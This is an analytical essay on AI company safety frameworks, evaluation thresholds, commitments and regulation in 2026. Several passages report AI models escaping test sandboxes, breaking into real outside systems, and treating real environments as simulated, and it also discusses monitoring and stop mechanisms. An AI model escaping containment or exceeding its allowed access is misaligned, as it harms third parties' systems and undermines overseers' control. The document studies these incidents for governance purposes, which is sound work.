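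Later models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but such studies often give ambiguous results, partly because stronger models have appeared by the time the studies finish. The *grey zone* is the range in which tests can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

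The usefulness of a slow trial in the grey zone depends on its result. Suppose the trial takes nine months and the company releases a stronger model every three months. If novices succeed with the old model, they would very probably succeed with its successors, so the finding is still useful. If they fail, the company has learned only about a model that is three generations old.

Anthropic had the same difficulty judging whether a model could automate AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. OpenAI has also acted without waiting for certainty, planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

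This precautionary approach works well when the safeguards disrupt so little that a false alarm is acceptable. Classifiers that block a narrow set of weapons questions, for example, make little difference to most users. The approach works less well if the promised response is to stop training for several months. The company then has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't quite reached the threshold, and nobody can prove it wrong while the test results are ambiguous.

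### What sets off action at each company

Company policies have much in common. The shared elements listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting development, full efforts to bring out a model's abilities in tests, and timetables for evaluations. The policies differ more in what a company must do once a model reaches a threshold.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Its main table separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. For automated AI research, the industry recommendations call for security one level below SL5, while Anthropic's own plans list research projects on security, complete logs of critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed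 risk reports. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised to pause if the necessary safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

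On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared this threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and counting expected progress is a sensible way to add a safety buffer. But the planned response consists mostly of tasks to complete, and it doesn't require delaying any particular release.

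According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause even when no threshold requires it.

OpenAI's framework links test results to releases more clearly. OpenAI can't release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's first framework was stricter about Critical capabilities. As Karnofsky described it in 2024, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that was still Critical after safeguards.

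Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Its 2024 framework gave the company a lot of discretion when safeguards were missing, since it could either halt or add protocols such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version required a *safety case* to be reviewed before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of systems with some AI research abilities.

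| Company | What triggers action | What the company does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Release and storage of weights |
| Anthropic | AI research automated, or progress doubled by automation | Security projects, logging, alignment tests, reviewed risk reports | Training and internal use |
| OpenAI | High capability | Holds the model until safeguards are good enough | Release |
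| OpenAI | Critical capability | Adds safeguards whether or not it plans a release | Training onwards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Reviews a safety case | General release, and large-scale internal use for some AI research abilities |

The last column matters most to a planner worried about 2027, because a policy that applies only at release would take effect too late for a model that speeds up AI research in-house.

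### Five stages

The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. A developer should therefore make a separate decision at each of five stages.

During *further training*, a model may not have had all its safety training yet, and it takes huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes mathematics problem. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It can stop a run and resume it later from a saved copy.

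*Internal use* begins when employees take the model out of isolation for their ordinary work. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before granting this access, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it if it doesn't, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal use. Withdrawing a model from staff is easy, but by then it may have written code that the company depends on or helped to train its successor.

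OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the EU. The framework applies to models released outside the company, but only "in some cases" to internal use.

*Limited access* lets the developer choose who can use a model. OpenAI offers stronger cybersecurity abilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and a life-science model to vetted researchers. If something goes wrong, the developer knows whom to contact and can withdraw access, although users keep whatever the model has already given them.

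*General release* brings many more users, including some who try to misuse the model. OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it searches for misuse across several accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show. It can still withdraw the model, but by then customers may have built products on it.

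Publishing *open weights* is irreversible, and anyone can then remove the safeguards, so the right test for this stage should measure what a model can do without safeguards. A model with the weapons capability would fail Karnofsky's conditions as soon as the developer published its weights, because terrorists could download them.

### When the test itself causes harm

Some of the most important pauses in 2026 began with accidents. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the models broke out of the test environment and entered part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities.

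Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a policy that took effect only at a release decision would never have covered it. On 4 July, an internal service that the models were misusing became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident the next day.

OpenAI then stopped some research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

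Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors should also raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and that staff have to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when nobody is sure. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, whether or not anything goes wrong.

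In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The planned trigger helped because the rating required stricter security, but the July break-in had already happened and involved a different model.

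A second accident tested the new rules on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

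OpenAI had a safety case for this run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two of its assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but the step from detection to stopping the run failed. A safety case should therefore also give evidence that the stop mechanism works.

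OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it fixed the gap and attacked its own defences to find others. It abandoned the affected model's training and planned a new run. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

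OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and outside use. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. A central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output from frontier models also stops if that system fails. Ten thousand agents each taking one action a minute would take about 1.5 million actions in two and a half hours, but fewer than 6,000 in 35 seconds.

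The reviews have already delayed products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often a review has changed a decision, but holding back a finished model is better evidence that reviews matter than simply having a review procedure.

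Other developers had similar accidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By 9 September, it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta's models also reached real organisations during tests.

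Developers should therefore write separate stopping rules for testing before a test begins. Any contact with a real outside system should stop the test immediately, even if the model appears to treat that system as simulated. Someone on duty should have the authority to stop the test without asking the team that wants the results. The stop mechanism should be separate from the programs that researchers write for each experiment, and staff should rehearse using it. Staff should also agree before the test on what has to be fixed before testing can resume after a stop.

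The case for stopping a test early is strong because a false alarm loses the company only a day of results if the test restarts the next morning, whereas a real escape that is allowed to continue may damage other people's systems. Tests with reduced safeguards need the strictest isolation, although a developer may be tempted to treat them as routine because no customer is involved.

### From test result to decision

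The table below uses the weapons example to illustrate how three test outcomes link to the five stages. "Low" means that the model fails good quick tests by a wide enough margin to leave a safety buffer. "Present" means that it passes the hardest practical tests, and "unclear" covers results between the two.

| Stage | Low | Unclear | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continue, and test again at the next checkpoint | Continue only in isolation, and finish the safeguards | Pause until security and monitoring pass a review |
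| Internal use | Allow, with normal monitoring | Allow for named teams, with safeguards on and all use logged | Allow only for testing the model and its safeguards |
| Limited access | Allow | Allow vetted users, with safeguards on | Allow vetted users only after outsiders fail to break the safeguards |
| General release | Allow after standard tests | Allow only if safeguards withstand determined attacks | Hold until outsiders approve both safeguards and security |
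| Open weights | Allow if tests with safeguards removed are also low | Don't publish | Don't publish |

Developers will probably use the middle column most, so they should spend more effort on it than on the other two. It covers unclear results, which require much the same safeguards as positive ones but allow some work to continue. A developer that barred all use of a model after an unclear result might wait years for a trial to clear it, and have long since replaced it by then.

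The table is also a reason to test the safeguards as quickly as the models. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that could find holes in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early. If such a method is automated, the company can use it on each new model without waiting for hundreds of people to look for holes.

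A "low" result for one model shouldn't clear a stronger successor, and it should expire even for the same model, because further training can make it out of date. A developer could let it expire after three months or a set amount of additional training, whichever comes first. A "present" result should carry over to every stronger model unless new tests give good reason to withdraw it.

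## Making commitments hold under pressure

When developers promise to stop at a danger point, they usually do so years before reaching it, while the promise requires no sacrifice. By the time a model reaches that point, the company may have customers waiting for it and rivals a few months behind. The promise may also turn out to be a bad one, because the people who wrote it were guessing about systems that didn't exist yet. A good commitment is hard to break for convenience but can be changed for sound reasons, and few people have managed to write one that meets both conditions.

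People in the field talk about being "tied to the mast", after Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His plan worked because his crew had orders to ignore him. An AI company that makes a promise only to itself has nobody else to hold it to that promise when it wants to change course.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had one. The policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that this commitment implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

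| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets capability levels, required safeguards and an implied pause |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Allows more time between tests and widens the escape clause |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Splits the AI research threshold into a lower and a higher one |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the implied pause and adds roadmaps, risk reports and industry-wide recommendations |
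| April–July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Clarifies the research threshold, revises a weapons threshold and adds outside oversight, among other changes |

The lapses Anthropic admitted in the first year were small, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Pausing would have required a far greater sacrifice than meeting that deadline.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy starts from a lower standard for future safeguards and raises it if others raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead, whereas the old policy started from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. The new version also made security strong enough to stop theft by most governments a recommendation for the whole industry, although Anthropic kept all the protections it already had.

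The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Version 2 required the company to explain how it had reduced misalignment risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out this ability in its newest model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, an AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

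In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The risk reports can cover models that only employees use. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those of other developers.

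### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives his personal reasons.

He had expected a model to cross a single clear threshold, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. Instead, Anthropic's test results were unclear. Anthropic adds that its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

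This is a good objection to a trigger that requires proof of danger, but a much weaker one to a trigger that applies when the company can't rule danger out. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in this second way in May 2025.

The downsides of a pause also distorted the tests. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Even so, such pressure makes reassuring statements less informative.

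Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that the company never falsely reports a crossing. If it reports 80% of real crossings, its silence lowers the probability to 17%. If pressure reduces that share to 20%, silence lowers the probability only to 44%. A stricter penalty for crossing a threshold can therefore leave outsiders knowing less about whether a model has crossed it.

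Some of the promised safeguards were also out of reach. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would have models requiring protection against attacks by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either pursue long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. By contrast, making Claude refuse to help with biological weapons was a difficult but achievable goal, and many busy teams cooperated because of it. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

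He is probably right about what motivates staff, but a promise to pause is meant for the case in which the safeguards can't be ready in time. If they can't be, that is a reason to keep the promise and pause. Dropping it makes sense only if pausing would do more harm than good.

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, some companies not far behind would welcome the chance to overtake it. He expects a lone pause would also make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. A company in the lead is also more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

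Events later in 2026 weaken this argument a little. Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI then paused some of its training after accidents, for two weeks in August and for eleven days starting in September, and Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models in November. These short pauses show that a company can stop for days or weeks without a treaty, but not that it could stop for the years that state-proof security might take.

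### Was it ever a commitment?

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, and urging critics to hold it to the thresholds. For years, the same commenter had told employees that protection against state hackers was unachievable and had correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

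Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. But he points out that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes a change that took him a year of effort. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits instead of treating any loosening as dishonourable.

The critics are right about the word, because other people can't rely on a promise that its maker can cancel whenever keeping it looks unwise, even if cancelling takes a lot of paperwork. The internal effort that Karnofsky describes does slow changes, but Anthropic controls how much effort a change requires. Anthropic now calls the policy its "voluntary framework", which is accurate.

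But Anthropic did put the ASL-3 protections in place and has kept them, so it goes too far to consider all safety commitments by AI companies worthless, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports some outsiders now do. Williams and Freund disliked the loss of the pause at first, but on a closer reading they concluded that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

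A planner can treat such a policy as good evidence of what a company intends to do when the sacrifice is moderate, but as poor evidence of what it will do when the sacrifice is very large.

### Rigid, free or reviewed

Whether a promise should be revisable depends on how likely it is to be mistaken and on who decides whether to revise it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose keeping a promise to pause does 30 units of good if the promise was sound and 30 units of harm if it was a mistake. Suppose also that a company free to revise always drops a mistaken promise, but under pressure drops a sound one 80% of the time too. An outside reviewer who has to approve any change makes the right decision 80% of the time, whether the promise is sound or mistaken.

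| Chance that the promise is mistaken | Nobody can change it | The company can change it | A reviewer must approve changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 5.4 | 21 |
| 25% | 15 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 75% | −15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The rigid promise is best if the chance of a mistake is below 20%, and the reviewer is best between 20% and 75%. Karnofsky argues that he can't write a pause rule he would trust, which implies that the chance of a mistake is high. That is a good reason to avoid the second column, but it doesn't justify choosing the third over the fourth, as version 3.0 mostly did.

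The company could also make some parts of its policy harder to waive or change than others. A rule that testers must stop when a model reaches a real outside system is unlikely to be a mistake and would do little harm if it were, so nobody should be able to waive it during a test. A rule about which security standard a model will need in 2030 should be open to revision because it is much more likely to be wrong.

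### Escape clauses

An escape clause sets out in advance when a company may stop keeping its promise. Anthropic's first one applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it promised to press the American government to regulate the risk.

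The wider clause made the promise depend on the least careful rival. If Anthropic has five serious competitors and each independently has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold without equivalent safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so a promise with that exception will usually lapse by the time it matters.

METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, had suggested making the exception embarrassing to use. A company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate. Karnofsky now thinks the evidence would be less clear than this wording implied. He also expects that using the exception would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that they could drop their commitments when they became inconvenient.

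Williams and Freund also warn that a company relying on such a clause has a reason to argue that it adds little to the danger its rivals already pose. Several companies could each say this about the others, and all go ahead.

An escape clause would work better if someone outside the company had to confirm that the rival lacked the safeguards, and if the exemption ended after, say, 90 days unless the reviewer renewed it. The company should also have to keep every safeguard that doesn't slow it down. For example, it should still have to protect a model's weights, even when a rival's carelessness might justify continuing to train the model.

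### Triggers from the past

Thresholds can also move because people get used to what AI does. The writer Michael Dickens has proposed *retroactive if-then commitments* to prevent this. Developers would decide what triggers they would have set several years ago, and act as if they had set them. Someone in 2020 might well have promised to pause if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. Dickens concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on which safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

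The proposal is a useful check on shifting standards, but a poor rule for deciding when to stop. Nobody can know what people would have written, so anyone can imagine a promise that supports the conclusion they want. Past fears were also sometimes excessive. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, and the widespread misuse it had feared did not follow. An honest list of triggers from that time might have stopped AI development at a system much weaker than those in today's phones. Waiting for researchers to agree could also go on indefinitely, since they disagree about most safeguards.

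Written promises are a better guide. Before loosening a threshold, a company could publish what each earlier version of its promises would require of it now, and why it is no longer doing that. Under that practice, Anthropic would have had to explain in February 2026 why it was removing the entry-level researcher threshold just as that threshold became hard to rule out. There may have been a good explanation, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, but readers had to work out for themselves that one was needed.

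### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared in the documents for its planned share offering that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and deleted a line saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

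The policy requires more than a plausible link between automation and a doubled pace of progress. Anthropic has to compare its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also seem likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues.

Relying on expected progress, as Anthropic did, is sensible because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the expected speed-up. METR saw forecasts for future models when it assessed the company, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing them.

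The declaration supports Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once an unwelcome finding no longer forced it to stop. Nine months after he made that prediction, Anthropic announced such a finding on uncertain evidence. But it had given up the commitment to stop in exchange for that honesty, and it was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced the finding. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

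The securities filing adds some outside enforcement, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. This protects people who buy the shares, but it gives no one else a way to make Anthropic change how it trains its models.

### Who should decide that a trigger has been reached?

A company knows its own models best, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavorable assessment of them. It can also overlook its own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that Anthropic's own report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological weapons, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. In that report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

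METR reviewed that estimate in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

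A verdict of this kind goes out of date quickly. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, each improvement weakens the reassurance. The review covered models from July and appeared on 20 October, so its verdict was already three months old when readers first saw it.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

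The October review was a light one, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. The company has since offered better terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, but readers may still not see all the evidence for its conclusions, as METR's redacted November assessment shows.

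*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

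Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic act on the problems it finds and reports, but wrong about METR's usefulness. METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked, and without its work outsiders would have known much less about the acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. AI evaluators mostly have to use judgement because they lack agreed rules like those accountants use to check a company's books. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

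The best arrangement for 2027 would have the company collect the evidence, an evaluator it can't dismiss judge whether that evidence rules out a threshold crossing, and a public authority enforce the response. If the company and the evaluator disagreed, the threshold would count as crossed. Under that rule, Anthropic's research threshold would have counted as crossed for its mid-July models, because METR considered a crossing plausible. That was almost four months before the company declared the threshold met. At twice the old pace, that gap holds as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

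This rule would cause more false alarms, so the first response should be something like tighter monitoring and a short hold on new internal uses. A long pause should require stronger evidence.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its main requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

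SB 53 turns a company's promise into a legal duty, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California probably can't enforce the more ambitious goals in the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal use. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. SB 53 also lets a company change even a strong framework, provided it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

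New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size might persuade a company to file a report on time. But if a company has $500 billion in computing deals, as Calvin says Anthropic does, they would hardly affect whether it delays a leading model.

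The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk, at least partly by what their models can do, and agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also have to estimate when they will reach the next level, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Neither of the other two sets of rules requires anything like a timeline from developers. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

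These penalties are large enough to matter. But the developer chooses the risk levels and decides what counts as acceptable, so the AI Office would have to show that the developer's judgement was unreasonable, which would be hard in borderline cases.

### Proposals for enforced pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, and nobody can enforce it. Its value is in starting work on verification, which takes a long time to develop and would have to exist before any agreement to slow down could hold.

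Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

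The wait applies at the right stage, since a model can speed up research long before its release. It would also slow progress more as AI development got faster. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build, and work on the next can't start until the wait is over. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by 25–33%. If automation cut the building time to two months, the same wait would slow progress by 50–60%. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because the older model could keep working during the wait.

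Sixty to ninety days is enough time to attack a model's safeguards and run quick tests, but not to complete a nine-month laboratory trial. The law would need to specify what happens if the results are still unclear when the wait ends. It would also have to define "much stronger". If developers could choose their own definition, they could split one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait.

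A shared rule is a good answer to Karnofsky's worry about rivals. A company that leads by two months would fall behind if it alone had to wait 90 days, but it would keep its lead if every developer had to wait that long after its own large improvements. A shared rule works only for developers the law can reach, and an American law couldn't make a Chinese company wait.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a slowdown may suit a company that is already ahead. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Amodei's company was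 developing AI about twice as fast as the year before while he called for restraint.

The charge fits Anthropic's leaked draft bill better than it fits the wait. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. The wait would burden the fastest companies most, and it would not burden a small firm that builds ordinary products. Whatever Amodei's motives, legislators can test a proposal by checking whether it would stop its sponsor from doing something it now wants to do. They can also reduce the risk of capture by letting an agency with its own experts set the thresholds, and by barring evaluators from depending on one company for their income.

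| Measure | What sets it off | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A capability, or an observed or expected doubling of progress | Anthropic |
| SB 53 | Size of the developer and its models, then incidents and regular reporting dates | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | The same kinds of trigger, from 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability-based risk levels that the developer defines, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, through the AI Act |
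| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposed wait | A much stronger model | The American government, if Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request, if Congress passes it |

Congress is unlikely to put any of these proposals into effect by mid-2027. In the meantime, a company that wants others to believe its promises could bind itself by contract. For example, it could place a large sum with an independent trustee, who would pay it out if an evaluator found that the company had passed a threshold without the promised safeguards. The contract could allow revisions only after six months' notice, so that the company could correct a mistaken promise but couldn't abandon a sound one as soon as it became expensive to keep.

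## Reviewing the plan as dates pass

If top-expert AI has arrived by January 2028, the need to revise a plan made in December 2026 will be obvious. If it hasn't, some people will conclude that the danger was imaginary and others that it is just a year late, but the lack of top-expert AI by that date isn't enough to support either conclusion.

### What a quiet 2027 would show

The illustrative planning distribution gives top-expert AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 30% chance of arriving in 2028–2030, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. If 2027 passes without it, the planner removes the first 20% and divides the other figures by the remaining 80%. The chance for 2028–2030 then rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the chance for later or never from 50% to 62.5%.

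The expected date also moves later. The median was the end of 2030, but the chance of arrival by then is now only 37.5%. If the original forecast assigned four percentage points to each of the first few years after 2030, the new median is mid-2033. Life expectancy works the same way. A 70-year-old is more likely than a newborn to die between 70 and 80, but can also expect to die at a later age, because dying young is no longer possible.

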